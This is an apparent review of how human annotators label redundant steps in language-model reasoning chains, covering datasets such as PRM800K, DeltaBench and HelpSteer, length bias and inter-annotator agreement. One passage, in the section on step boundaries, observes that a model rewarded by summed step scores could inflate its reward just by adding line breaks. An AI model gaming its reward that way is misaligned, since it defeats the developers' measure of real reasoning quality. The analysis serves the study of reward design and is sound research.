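He, Li and colleagues had annotators judge every part of a chain. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, present DeltaBench, a set of 1,236 long chains on mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. The models QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking wrote the chains, which average 4,418 tokens. People with master's degrees and doctorates then labelled them in sections, each meant to cover one sub-task. For every section they answered four questions:

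1. Does it introduce a new method or strategy?
2. Is it useful, in the sense that it can help to lead to the right answer?
3. Does it contain an error, and if so, where does the error begin and how should it be corrected?
4. Does it contain reflection, meaning that the model reconsiders its own work, and is that reflection correct?

Annotators again judged usefulness by progress, though they could do so with the finished chain in front of them. He and colleagues report that 73 per cent of the reasoning was useful on average, and they call the other 27 per cent redundant. That is a broader use of the word than in PRM800K, where a neutral step has to be correct. The definition of usefulness doesn't exclude sections that fail to help because they are wrong, so the 27 per cent may include them. He and colleagues also used automatic checks to select chains that were likely to contain errors, so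 the share of useless sections is probably higher than in ordinary output from the same models.

They also count a reflection as effective if it leads to the right answer, and report that about 67.8 per cent of reflections were useless. This judgement is made in hindsight, so it cannot show whether reflecting was a good habit.

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, labelled agents, which are models that act through outside tools such as search engines and command lines. Their set contains 1,000 attempts at 200 tasks by five models, with 8,509 labelled steps. A step is one message from the agent, which may include a call to a tool. Annotators chose between three labels:

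- **+1:** the step is correct and clearly advances the task, for instance by using a tool properly, narrowing down the possibilities or correcting an earlier mistake.
- **0:** the step is reasonable but has little effect on progress. Examples are a valid web address that returns an error, a redundant restatement, a partial plan with no new insight, and an action whose result is ambiguous.
- **−1:** the step is wrong or counterproductive. This includes breaking a policy and repeating a failed action without changing the strategy.

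Fan and colleagues explain that an agent often has to learn how an environment behaves by trial and error, so they included the 0 label to avoid penalising steps that gather necessary information. Their annotators also kept labelling after a mistake, but gave −1 to every later step that depended on it until the agent corrected the mistake or moved to an unrelated sub-task. This rule prevents a valid deduction from a false premise from earning credit. It also hides unnecessary steps, because a step that only restates a wrong result gets the same −1 as the steps that build on it.

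Two people with degrees in computer science labelled each attempt and gave the same label to 89.1 per cent of the steps, with a chance-corrected agreement score of 0.767. They then settled their differences by discussion. Both could see official solutions and labels from three language models, but were told to verify each step themselves. The final labels matched each model's only 66.9 to 72.1 per cent of the time, so the annotators were not just copying, though the shared hints may still have raised their agreement with each other. Only 2.6 to 10.2 per cent of steps were neutral, depending on the task set and whether the attempt succeeded, so two people could agree on 89 per cent of all steps and still often disagree about which ones were neutral.

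The table sets out who judged what in each project, and which test of necessity the judgement most resembles.

| Scheme | Judge | Unit | Where labelling ends | Closest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K, second phase, by Lightman and colleagues | Screened annotators | Line | First negative step | Progress |
| ROSCOE's redundancy category, by Golovneva and colleagues | Expert judges | Chain, with its steps | End of the chain | Logical necessity |
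| DeltaBench, by He and colleagues | Graduates in various disciplines | Section | End of the chain | Progress, with hindsight |
| AgentProcessBench, by Fan and colleagues | Computer science graduates | Message | End of the attempt | Progress |
| VersaPRM, by Zeng and colleagues | A language model | Paragraph | First BAD step | Progress, then discarded |

None of these labels measures causal necessity, because nobody deleted or altered a step and reran the model. The schemes also don't specify a reader, although PRM800K's condition that a step be easy to verify makes the annotator stand in for one.

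### Where one step ends

The units in the table range from a line to a whole sub-task, and the choice of unit can change the labels without any change in the text. Suppose that a rectangular garden has an area of 84 square metres and is 5 metres longer than it is wide, and the question is how wide it is. A model writes this paragraph:

> We need the width of the garden. Call it w, so the length is w + 5 and w(w + 5) = 84. This is a quadratic, and those can be awkward. Trying w = 6 gives 66, which is too small. Trying w = 7 gives 84, so the width is 7 metres.

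If the whole paragraph is one step, an annotator following PRM800K's definitions would label it positive, since it is correct and reaches the answer. It contains no redundant steps. If each sentence is a step, the labels might be as follows.

| Sentence | Likely label |
|---|---|
| We need the width of the garden. | Neutral |
| Call it w, so the length is w + 5 and w(w + 5) = 84. | Positive |
| This is a quadratic, and those can be awkward. | Neutral |
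| Trying w = 6 gives 66, which is too small. | Neutral or positive |
| Trying w = 7 gives 84, so the width is 7 metres. | Positive |

Now two or three steps out of five are redundant. If training adds up the step scores, with 1 for a positive step and 0 for a neutral one, the same words score 1 when the whole paragraph is one step and 2 or 3 when each sentence is a step. The second sentence could be split further into separate sentences that name the width, give the length and state the equation, and an annotator could reasonably label all three positive. A model trained on this sum could therefore raise its reward just by adding line breaks.

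An error affects the labels in the same way. If the model had written 68 instead of 66, the whole paragraph would get a negative label. If people labelled each sentence separately, only the fourth would get one, and under the rule from PRM800K's second phase, the last sentence would have no label even though it contains the right answer.

He and colleagues chose large units because long chains contain so many steps that labelling each one is hard work, and because they found many steps too small or too slight to judge. They split each chain at blank lines and had GPT-4 group the pieces into sections, with a short summary of each, for people to judge. Grouping makes the work manageable and probably suits wasted sub-tasks, such as an abandoned method that runs for a page. But an unnecessary sentence inside a useful section isn't counted. DeltaBench's figure of 27 per cent therefore measures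 wasted sub-tasks, and it can't be compared with the share of neutral lines in PRM800K.

Reporting the share of words instead of the share of steps would solve part of the problem, because a short remark would no longer count as much as a long calculation. It wouldn't help with a step that mixes necessary and unnecessary text, since the whole step still gets only one label.

### What the neutral label covers

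The three doubtful sentences about the garden are doubtful for different reasons. The opening restates the question, the remark about quadratics makes no progress, and the trial of w = 6 is a reasonable attempt that doesn't work. All three could be labelled neutral, but it's hard to think of one reward that would suit them all.

A restatement adds few words and may help the model keep to the question, so its reward should probably be close to zero, minus a penalty for the extra length. Stalling does little harm once but a lot when it continues. xlinker1's copy of the OpenAI instructions gives the example of finding the last digit of 2<sup>10000</sup>. If a model writes out 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and so on, noting each last digit, annotators should mark the early steps Great because they add information. Somewhere between 2<sup>6</sup> and 2<sup>10</sup>, the model should have identified the repeating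 cycle 2, 4, 8, 6, and further steps are only Okay. Each line contains the same kind of calculation, but its label depends on how many such lines came before, so a suitable penalty would have to grow with the length of the run.

Exploration, by contrast, should not be penalised for failing. The trial of w = 6 shows that the width must be larger, and penalising failed trials would discourage trying, much as penalising fruitless checks would discourage checking. The schemes rate such steps differently. According to xlinker1's copy, a reasonable attempt in the wrong direction can still be Great, because OpenAI wanted the model to learn to recover from such attempts. Under Fan and colleagues' definitions, exploration with little effect gets 0. Zeng and colleagues' rubric allows a logical approach in the wrong direction to be GOOD, but also lists steps that lead to dead ends as BAD.

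Some redundant steps get a negative label instead of a neutral one. Both xlinker1's copy and Zeng and colleagues' rubric label going in circles as Bad, and AgentProcessBench gives −1 for repeating a failed action. Since some neutral steps are also not redundant, the neutral label does not reliably identify the redundant steps in a dataset.

These differences would matter once the labels were used as rewards. If each positive step scores +1 and the scores are added up, a chain with four positive steps and six neutral ones totals 10 when neutral steps also score +1, as Lightman and colleagues chose when ranking solutions. Adding six neutral restatements raises the total to 16. If neutral steps score 0, the total is 4 with or without the restatements, so nothing discourages the endless sequences of the first phase. If they score −1, the total is −2 and the restatements lower it to −8, but failed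 trials are penalised equally, and so are plans like the one to factorise both numbers in OpenAI's example.

Separate labels would make it possible to treat these cases differently. DeltaBench's labels already partly distinguish them. A correct section that introduces a new strategy but isn't useful is likely to be a failed exploration, whereas one that introduces no new strategy and isn't useful is more likely to be stalling or repetition. However, this requires annotators to make four judgements per section instead of one.

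## How people rate or compare whole chains of reasoning

Labelling every step of a long chain is slow, so many projects ask for one judgement of a whole text instead. An annotator either rates the text on a scale or chooses between two texts. Neither method records which steps the annotator disliked. In the first two datasets described in this section, annotators judged the answers that models gave to users, not the chains of thought written before those answers.

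### Rating an answer for verbosity

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, had about 200 annotators in the United States rate 37,120 responses by a model from the company Nvidia. The annotators scored each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The points on the verbosity scale are:

- **0, succinct:** the response is as concise as it can be and adds nothing that the prompt didn't ask for.
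- **1, pretty short:** some words or details could still go.
- **2, average length:** the response is neither especially wordy nor especially concise.
- **3, moderately long:** it could still grow before it became fully detailed or rambling.
- **4, verbose:** it is particularly lengthy, wordy or detailed for what the user would expect.

Under the guidelines, a response can score a 4 for verbosity because it is repetitive and incoherent or because it contains "rich and insightful detail", so a high score is not in itself a criticism. Redundant and repeated information lowers the coherence score. A response that scores high on verbosity and low on coherence may therefore be padded, but contradictions and confusing sentences lower coherence too.

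The rating also depends on what the user asked. If the question needs a yes or no, "yes" is succinct, and a response that restates the question and explains the answer is verbose. By that standard, almost any chain of thought for a yes-or-no question would count as verbose, including the parts a reader would need to check the answer.

Annotators rated longer responses as slightly more helpful. Verbosity had a correlation of 0.26 with helpfulness, compared with 0.63 for coherence and 0.85 for correctness. Wang, Dong and colleagues suggest that long responses may contain more relevant information. However, the responses they studied averaged only 497 characters. A chain of 10,000 tokens is roughly eighty times as long, so we can infer little from this correlation about how people would rate one.

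They trained a model to write text that matched requested scores, rather than using the scores as a penalty. Its average response grew from 422 to 1,125 characters as they raised the requested verbosity, which they set to 4 for their main results. A developer could request a lower verbosity to get shorter text, but the ratings don't identify which parts should be cut.

### Choosing between two answers

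As the number of responses to a prompt grows, rating each one takes fewer judgements than comparing every pair. Ten responses need ten ratings but 45 comparisons, though each comparison may be easier to make than a rating. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, describe comparisons as easy to collect but poor in information, because they usually omit the strength of the preference and the reasons for it.

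In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected both of these missing details. Their dataset has 40,476 pairs of responses from 17 models popular in August 2024. Three to five people judged each pair, rating one response as slightly better, better or much better than the other, or marking neither as valid. They also justified their choice in one or two sentences.

Under the guidelines, verbosity should usually have no direct effect on the ranking, because annotators should already have penalised irrelevant detail under coherence and missing information under correctness. But if two responses seem tied, annotators should slightly prefer the shorter one. Some of the preferences for short responses in the data may therefore come from this rule rather than the annotators' own taste.

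Wang, Zeng and colleagues searched the justifications for keywords and found that 31.2 per cent contained at least one word from their verbosity list. The list includes "concise" and "succinct", but also "comprehensive", "thorough" (usually a compliment), "verbose" (usually a complaint) and neutral words such as "detail" and "length", so the figure is not the share of choices that favoured brevity. The words most relevant to unnecessary steps, "redundant", "repetitive" and "unnecessary", are on the coherence list, along with "clear" and "confusing". Words from the coherence list appeared in 49.5 per cent of justifications.

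The share of justifications that mentioned length or detail was 38.0 per cent for programming tasks, probably because the guidelines asked those annotators to consider whether the code had enough comments. It was 46.5 per cent in an earlier dataset by the same company, where justifications were more than twice as long. The search covered only very common words, so it will have missed some justifications that described length in another way. It shows that annotators often mention length or detail, but not whether they prefer more or less of it.

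### What one choice leaves open

Suppose that a coat costs 60 pounds after a discount of 25 per cent, and the question is what it cost before. One model writes a short solution: 60 / 0.75 = 80, so the coat cost 80 pounds. Another writes a full one:

1. The discount is 25 per cent, so 60 pounds is three quarters of the old price.
2. One quarter is 60 / 3 = 20 pounds.
3. Four quarters are 4 × 20 = 80 pounds.
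4. Check: 25 per cent of 80 is 20, and 80 − 20 = 60.
5. The coat cost 80 pounds.

An annotator compares two correct solutions and chooses the short one over the full one, which explains more and includes a check. At least five explanations fit that choice. The table lists them, with what each predicts if the annotator then sees a trimmed solution, which is the full one without its check.

| Why she chose the short solution | Short or trimmed? | Full or trimmed? |
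|---|---|---|
| She prefers fewer words, whatever they say | Short | Trimmed |
| She likes the explanation but dislikes the check | Trimmed | Trimmed |
| She likes the check but dislikes the explanation | Short | Full |
| She prefers one division to working in quarters | Short | No prediction |
| She saw no difference and followed the rule for ties | Short | Trimmed |

To remove what she disliked, training should remove the check in one case and keep it in another. A justification such as "the response is more concise" would fit almost every row. Even the two extra comparisons can't distinguish a strong preference for brevity from a tie.

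Identifying the unwanted steps from a choice between two chains gets much harder as the chains get longer. Any subset of a chain's steps could be the unwanted ones, which gives 32 possibilities for five steps and about a trillion for forty, but the choice has only two outcomes. If a reward model scores a chain by adding up scores for its steps, the choice implies only that one total is higher than the other, and any way of dividing those totals among the steps fits equally well.

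Explanations, checks and length seldom vary independently across the pairs, because longer chains tend to contain more explanations and checks. Even thousands of choices may therefore not separate their effects. Researchers could instead build pairs that differ in one step, as the full and trimmed solutions do, but they would need a separate comparison for each step and would save little effort compared with labelling the steps.

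### Preferences as regret

Adding up step scores also assumes that people judge a chain by what each step earned. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that people instead imagine how the reasoning will continue and compare it with what the writer could have done. On this view, a preference expresses regret over a missed alternative. In the notation used earlier for advantage, the regret of writing step $a$ after the text $s$ is

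$$\mathrm{Reg}(s,a) = V^{*}(s) - Q(s,a).$$

$V^{*}(s)$ is the expected result if the best possible writer continues from $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is, as before, the actual writer's expected result after adding $a$. (In the full theory, both values include a penalty for straying from a reference model.)

Regret can reveal habitual unnecessary steps that advantage does not. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, each step lowers the score by 0.01, and a model that already has the right answer always adds a second check that never finds an error. As in the Boolean case, the advantage is zero because the model always writes the step. The regret is 0.01 because the best writer would have stopped before the second check.

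But if length carries no penalty, the regret is also zero, because the answer is just as likely to be right after the check. The theory therefore explains a dislike of wasted steps only if annotators penalize the delay or the reading time. Kim and colleagues allow for discounting, which makes later rewards worth less, but they drop it from the approximation they use in training.

Two other consequences matter for redundancy labels. A sensible attempt that fails should cause little regret, since a good writer might have tried it too. The judgement also depends on which alternatives the annotator can think of. Someone who knows that dividing by 0.75 solves the coat problem may regret three of the steps in the full solution, while someone who doesn't may regret none.

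The evidence that people judge this way comes from psychological research on how they imagine alternatives to past events, not from studies of chains of thought. Kim and colleagues tested their training method on synthetic preference data and on pairs of correct and incorrect mathematics solutions. Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 80.5 per cent on GSM8K when trained with their method, against 77.3 per cent with direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains on pairs without a separate reward model. This result supports the method, but it can't confirm an account of human judgement, because people didn't supply the preferences.

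### Do people favour longer answers?

In ordinary comparisons, people seem to favour longer answers slightly. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of answers in several languages, reports that both people and model judges chose the longer answer somewhat more often than chance, and people did so a little more often than models. The tendency weakened when the answers differed by more than 100 words. But a longer answer may also be a better one, so these figures don't separate a preference for length from a preference for quality.

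Researchers can separate the effect of length from that of content by making an answer longer without saying more. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite answers to be more verbose, then rewrite the verbose versions back into plain ones. They compared the two rewrites so that any effect of rewriting itself would apply to both. For 100 pairs, three people each chose the better version or declared a tie, and the majority decided. The researchers made similar pairs for list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness.

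Reward models and model judges chose the verbose version 60.1 per cent of the time. Averaged over all five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for humans and +0.36 for a reward model. People therefore did not generally share the models' preference for these features, though the average doesn't show whether this is true of length in particular.

The rewrites may also have changed more than length. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' example, a plain sentence about the benefits of exercise becomes one that mentions jogging, thirty minutes a day and cortisol levels. This adds information and makes the sentence harder to read, so a person who rejected it might have been objecting to its vocabulary rather than its length. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) raises a similar concern about changes in fluency and style. An alternative it describes is to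 sample many answers and test statistically whether longer ones tend to be preferred, but then it is hard to ensure that the answers are equally good.

*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) uses a stricter control, comparing chains that follow the same plan and differ only in how fully the model wrote them out, although it measures accuracy and not human preference. In ordinary samples from Qwen3-4B, longer chains were less often correct (a correlation of −0.25), but problem difficulty again confounded the comparison. The relationship nearly disappeared among chains that shared a plan. Checking distinguished the more successful chains for some models, but restating and elaborating did not. A study of human raters could use the same design by asking them to compare a brief and a full version of one plan.

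People may also reward length because it makes an answer look reliable. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 179 participants explanations of three lengths and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. Most participants were not experts in the subjects, so they had to rely largely on the text. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that adding an explanation made people rely more on a model's answers, both correct and incorrect. A rater who can't check the answer may therefore choose the longer text whether or not its steps are needed.

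### Reactions to visible reasoning

People may react differently to chains of thought than to short answers, because a chain can run to many pages. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, showed 100 people one of four kinds of reasoning for questions about the timing of events: raw chains from DeepSeek-R1, summaries of those chains in under 100 words, explanations written afterwards, or short correct derivations produced by a program. When people rated whether they could follow each step, on a scale of 1 to 5, the raw chains scored 3.46 and the summaries 4.54. For mental demand, the raw chains scored 4.65 and the summaries 2.87.

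These results suggest that people find raw chains hard to read, but they don't establish that length is the reason. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) reports, for the same four types of text, that the raw chains were longer than the summaries. But summaries are also better ordered and leave out false starts, which could also make them easier to read.

In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), participants looking for errors in chains of thought complained that long ones overloaded them. They asked for a more concise format that highlighted the key assumptions and turning points. But one participant looked for errors where the model repeated itself, treating repetition as a sign of difficulty. Training the model to omit redundant steps would have removed the clue this participant used.

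*ReTrace* (2025) compares a raw chain with two interactive diagrams of it. *Watching AI Think* (2026) varies whether a chatbot displays its thinking and whether that thinking sounds supportive or expert, and finds that these differences affect how much people trust the chatbot and how empathetic it seems. None of these studies had people choose between a longer and a shorter version of the same visible reasoning, and nobody seems to have published one that did.

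### When the reasoning is hidden

Many products don't show users the chain, or show only a summary. Bhambri and colleagues note that OpenAI's gpt-oss models write a chain, a summary and an answer, and that the summary is the part meant for people. Users who see only the answer can judge whether it is correct, clear and a sensible length, and whether it was worth the wait, but they can't tell whether a long wait came from a hard problem, a slow server or the model repeating its checks.

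Users can judge more when they read a summary of the reasoning, but they are mostly judging the summary. Suppose one model checks its work once and another checks it nine times, and both summaries end with "I verified the result". Users would have no reason to rate the two differently, so a reward based on their ratings could not discourage the extra eight checks. Users also can't tell what a summary left out. In the study by Bhambri and colleagues, people rated the raw chains 3.33 and the summaries 4.54 for having no major gaps or missing steps, although each summary covered a whole chain in fewer than 100 words.

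Ratings of the answer can still affect the hidden chain. A reward for the whole response also reinforces the chain, so when users like an answer, training makes the redundant steps before it more likely too. If users prefer brief answers, the model may learn to shorten the answer but not the chain. Developers who want human judgements of the steps therefore have to show raters the full chain, even if the product's users never see it.

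## How far annotators agree on which steps were unnecessary

Annotators who see the full chain may still disagree about which steps the model could have left out. If they disagree often, a reward model trained on their labels will learn a blend of several opinions, or mostly noise. This disagreement is easy to underestimate because most steps in a typical chain are steps no annotator would mark as unnecessary, so two annotators can appear to agree closely even when they mark different steps.

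### Correcting for chance

Suppose two annotators, Ann and Ben, read the same 100 steps. Each marks 10 as unnecessary, including 4 that they both mark.

| | Ben: unnecessary | Ben: needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: unnecessary | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Ann: needed | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They gave the same label to 4 + 84 = 88 steps, so their raw agreement is 88 per cent. But suppose each had picked 10 steps at random. For any one step, the chance that both would mark it is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent, and the chance that neither would is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. They would therefore agree on about 82 per cent of steps without reading any of them. Cohen's kappa removes this chance agreement. Write $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance. Then

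$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.88 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.33.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Ann and Ben's agreement is a third of the way from chance to perfect. If they had marked no steps in common, their raw agreement would still have been 80 per cent, but kappa would have been −0.11.

Raw agreement is misleading here because 84 of the 88 agreements concern steps that neither Ann nor Ben marked. For training a model to leave steps out, the 16 steps that at least one of them marked matter more, and they agreed on only 4 of those. Kappa has a weakness too, because a few steps can change it a lot when a label is rare. If Ann and Ben had marked 6 steps in common instead of 4, kappa would have been 0.56.

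Other agreement coefficients apply the same correction to other kinds of data. Krippendorff's alpha allows any number of annotators and missing labels. Weighted kappa is for ratings on a scale and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

### When almost every step is relevant

Steps that annotators label irrelevant can be rare. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) presents REVEAL, a dataset of human labels for reasoning steps. Three language models wrote step-by-step answers to questions that needed both facts and inference, and five people judged each step, including whether it was relevant to answering the question. Of 3,360 steps, 98.6 per cent were labelled relevant and about 47 were not.

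An annotator who called every step relevant without reading it would match 98.6 per cent of these labels. Two annotators who each marked a random 1.4 per cent of steps as irrelevant would agree 97.2 per cent of the time. The language models that Jacovi and colleagues tested on this question all defaulted to "relevant", and scored close to zero on a measure that depends on finding the irrelevant steps.

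The dataset's published alphas are 0.49 for whether a source supported a step and 0.46 for whether a step followed logically. Both measure agreement about correctness, so neither shows how far people agreed about relevance.

The 98.6 per cent also doesn't mean that nearly every step was needed. Annotators were told to answer yes if the information in a step "might be helpful to answer the question", which could easily be true of a restatement. The answers averaged only 3.4 steps, and the models wrote them by imitating simple examples, which left little room for the repeated checks that fill the chains of later reasoning models.

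### Figures from related judgements

Three other studies measured something close to agreement on unnecessary steps, but each measured a different thing, so averaging or ranking their figures would make no sense.

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) measured agreement on verbosity, using the same 0 to 4 scale as the earlier HelpSteer. About 1,000 annotators in the United States rated whole responses, not steps, and the final dataset contains 21,362 responses. The paper reports a weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a 0 against a 4 counts 16 times as much as a 0 against a 1. The kappa for verbosity was 0.342 at first, 0.536 after improvements to the process and 0.548 after a last round of filtering.

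Coherence may be closer to redundancy than verbosity is, because repeated information lowers the coherence score under the HelpSteer guidelines. Agreement on coherence rose from 0.169 to 0.428. It was probably low partly because nearly all the responses were coherent, averaging 3.64 out of 4. When most items get almost the same score, chance agreement is high, and a few differences have a large effect on the coefficient.

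Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, asked hired annotators to judge 106 attempts by the model Fara-7B at tasks on websites, such as finding the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The same annotators judged both outcome and process, but they weren't asked about unnecessary steps. They judged whether a reasonable user would consider the task done (outcome) and how well the agent had carried it out, leaving aside obstacles it couldn't control (process). An agent that did everything right until a login page stopped it could therefore pass on process and fail on outcome.

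The annotators judged each attempt before and after seeing the verdict and reasoning of a model that checks them. The table shows how far the annotators agreed with each other on the 103 tasks that had two raters.

| Judgement | Raw agreement, before | Kappa, before | Raw agreement, after | Kappa, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 79.6% | 0.57 | 82.5% | 0.53 |
| Process, yes or no | 72.8% | 0.45 | 72.8% | 0.40 |
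| Process, score of at least 0.8 | 68.9% | 0.36 | Not measured | Not measured |

Rosset and colleagues conclude that judging process is inherently more subjective than judging outcome. That seems likely, and annotators agreed less about process in every comparison, but the sample is small. By a rough calculation, each kappa has a standard error of nearly 0.09, so the gap between 0.57 and 0.45 could be partly due to chance.

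After annotators saw the model's verdict, their raw agreement on outcomes rose but kappa fell. They changed 34 outcome judgements, 31 of them from success to failure, so "success" became a rarer label. The published figures imply that chance agreement rose from about 53 to 63 per cent, which lowered kappa. Rosset and colleagues describe the change as a slight improvement, which is true only of raw agreement.

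Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ARBOR*, come closest to measuring agreement on redundant steps, but they compared people's judgements with a program's rather than with each other's. ARBOR uses a language model to identify what each step does. Fixed rules then track which results the chain has established and flag failures such as deriving a result again, continuing after a complete and correct solution, and abandoning an approach that could still have worked. Four researchers in language processing read flagged steps with the surrounding text and judged whether each was the failure named. They confirmed 110 of the 176 cases they could decide (63 per cent). They confirmed 28 of 44 cases of repetition and 33 of 43 in which the chain continued after a correct solution.

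Only one person read each case, so none of these figures measures agreement between annotators. The annotators also saw only steps that ARBOR or a rival method had flagged, so it is unknown which steps they would have marked unprompted.

Some of the disagreement was about restatements. In ARBOR, a step counts as repetition if the model derives a result again, but not if it only states the result again. The annotators defined repetition more broadly. Li and colleagues showed one of them 45 restatements, and this annotator called 21 of them repetition, including 16 of the 25 that restated the model's own earlier results but only 5 of the 20 that restated facts given in the puzzle. This suggests that the annotator fairly consistently accepted restatements of the puzzle but objected to the model repeating its own results. Because only one annotator was tested, we can't tell how many people share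 this view.

### Why annotators disagree

Some disagreements are mistakes and some are differences of opinion, and a coefficient doesn't distinguish them.

Annotators may disagree without either making a mistake, because they apply different tests of necessity. In the six-step solution about the twelve pens, someone who marks as unnecessary whatever the derivation doesn't use will mark the restatement, the check and the unit price. Someone who marks whatever a numerate adult doesn't need will mark everything except the answer. The two agree on four of the six steps, which gives a kappa of 0.33, the same as Ann and Ben's.

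Li and colleagues found something similar when they traced why one annotator had rejected 12 of ARBOR's flags. In three cases, the program had misread the step. In three others, the annotator had applied their own definition of the failure. In five, the model was still finishing its solution, and the annotator treated its expressions of doubt as part of finishing. In the last, the model's stated reason for abandoning its approach was true. On this account, which comes from the program's developers, most of the disagreement was about what counts as a failure.

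Differences in skill can produce errors. Jacovi and colleagues examined 52 logical steps on which no more than two of the five annotators had agreed on a label. About 42 per cent involved a calculation or unit conversion that was hard to verify. An annotator who can't follow a conversion can't tell whether the answer depends on it, so their label may be a guess. Wang and colleagues removed prompts containing code from HelpSteer2 because their annotators weren't programmers. But skill also changes what a reader needs, so an expert and a beginner can disagree about whether a step is necessary without either being wrong.

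People can also agree about which steps are worst but use different cutoffs for marking them. Suppose Ben marks 20 steps instead of 10, and his 20 include all of Ann's 10. Their labels are consistent with the same ranking of steps, but kappa is only 0.62. In the computer-use study, for example, annotators scored each attempt's process from 0 to 1, and the two annotators' scores had a correlation of 0.62 and differed by 0.21 on average. Rosset and colleagues then counted 0.8 or more as a pass, which produced the lowest kappa in the table. Under that rule, scores of 0.78 and 0.82 count as a disagreement, while 0.2 and 0.75 count as agreement.

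People who share a test and a threshold still disagree when the boundaries between categories are unclear. A line such as "so Bob lives in house 5" might restate an earlier result, infer it again or check it. When Li and colleagues developed ARBOR, they had models write reference labels for distinctions like this, and a person settled the cases on which the models disagreed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the finished labels still treat some of these distinctions inconsistently. In REVEAL, disagreement about relevance contributed to 12 of the 52 disputed logical steps, even though annotators rarely labelled a step irrelevant. Annotators can also disagree because it is unclear where a step begins and ends, as in the paragraph about the garden.

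The last cause of disagreement is what the annotator knows about how the solution ended. In 11 of the cases about abandoned approaches, ARBOR's annotators couldn't tell from the text whether the approach would have worked. Li and colleagues then showed them the program's analysis of whether a solution was still reachable. The annotators settled 9 of the 11 and agreed with the analysis on 7. Labels for unnecessary steps depend on the same kind of knowledge, so an annotator who has read the whole solution may disagree about a detour with one who labels each step while reading.

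None of these studies reports giving annotators the same chains again some weeks later, which would be one way to separate mistakes from differences of opinion. If an annotator contradicted her own earlier labels as often as she contradicted another annotator's, most of the disagreement would probably be due to carelessness or guesswork. If she repeated her earlier labels, the two annotators would have different views about which steps are necessary.

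### What the remedies do to disagreement

Training annotators removes error when it corrects a misunderstanding. During the HelpSteer2 project, Wang and colleagues clarified how the guidelines applied to difficult cases, such as whether coherence should take earlier turns of a conversation into account. Agreement on verbosity rose from 0.342 to 0.536 over the same period, but other parts of the process changed too, so the full rise can't be attributed to the clarifications. Training can also raise agreement by deciding a question for the annotators. If the guidelines state that restatements count as unnecessary, for example, annotators will agree about restatements. That's reasonable as long as the guidelines are public and nobody presents the labels as what people in general think.

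Worked examples are probably better than written rules at teaching annotators where to draw a line, since a phrase like "too much checking" is hard to apply without an example. Rosset and colleagues' annotators began with 10 practice attempts with model answers. Their kappa for process was still only 0.45, though it might have been lower without the practice. Annotators also learn the judgement of whoever labelled the examples. In PRM800K's screening test, they likewise had to match the judgement of whoever had labelled the test, so the pass mark of 75 per cent doesn't measure how far they agreed with one another.

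An "undecided" option keeps guesses out of the data. In ARBOR it also showed that annotators lacked information, because most of those who were undecided could answer once they saw the program's analysis. The option hides disagreement only if researchers drop the undecided cases without reporting how many there were. Li and colleagues report them, and only 2 of ARBOR's 178 cases stayed undecided. Counting both as unconfirmed would lower the overall confirmation rate from 62.5 to 61.8 per cent. But a hard question can leave many cases undecided. About an eighth of the cases on abandoned approaches were undecided at first, and the 176 decided cases include some decisions that annotators made after seeing the program's analysis.

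Using several annotators reduces random errors. If each person mislabels a step 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three will be wrong 2.8 per cent of the time and a majority of five 0.9 per cent. Adding annotators doesn't help when people apply different tests. If 60 per cent of annotators would mark a check as unnecessary and 40 per cent would keep it, a larger panel only makes the majority view more likely to win, and the final label won't record the minority view. Jacovi and colleagues avoid this by publishing all five labels for each judgement, along with each annotator's written reason. A developer could then train on the share of annotators who gave a step a particular label instead of on a single yes-or-no label.

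Discarding disputed labels raises agreement even if no annotator becomes more accurate. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues had at least three people rate each response, and added two more when the helpfulness ratings were far apart. They kept only the three annotators who agreed most. Their contractor also removed the work of people who consistently disagreed with others. If five annotators chose yes-or-no labels by tossing coins, at least three would always give the same answer, so keeping the three who agreed most would produce perfect agreement. The effect in HelpSteer2 must be much weaker, since it used a five-point scale and most responses had only three annotators. Even so, the agreement coefficients calculated after filtering describe only the ratings that were kept, which were about half of all annotations.

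The last filter in HelpSteer2 shows how much agreement scores depend on which samples are discarded. It removed the samples on which annotators still differed by more than two points on helpfulness, about 10 per cent of the total. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.706 to 0.791, partly because the filter selected for it, while agreement on verbosity rose only from 0.536 to 0.548. Annotators who agreed on a response's helpfulness were therefore not much more likely to agree on whether it was too long.

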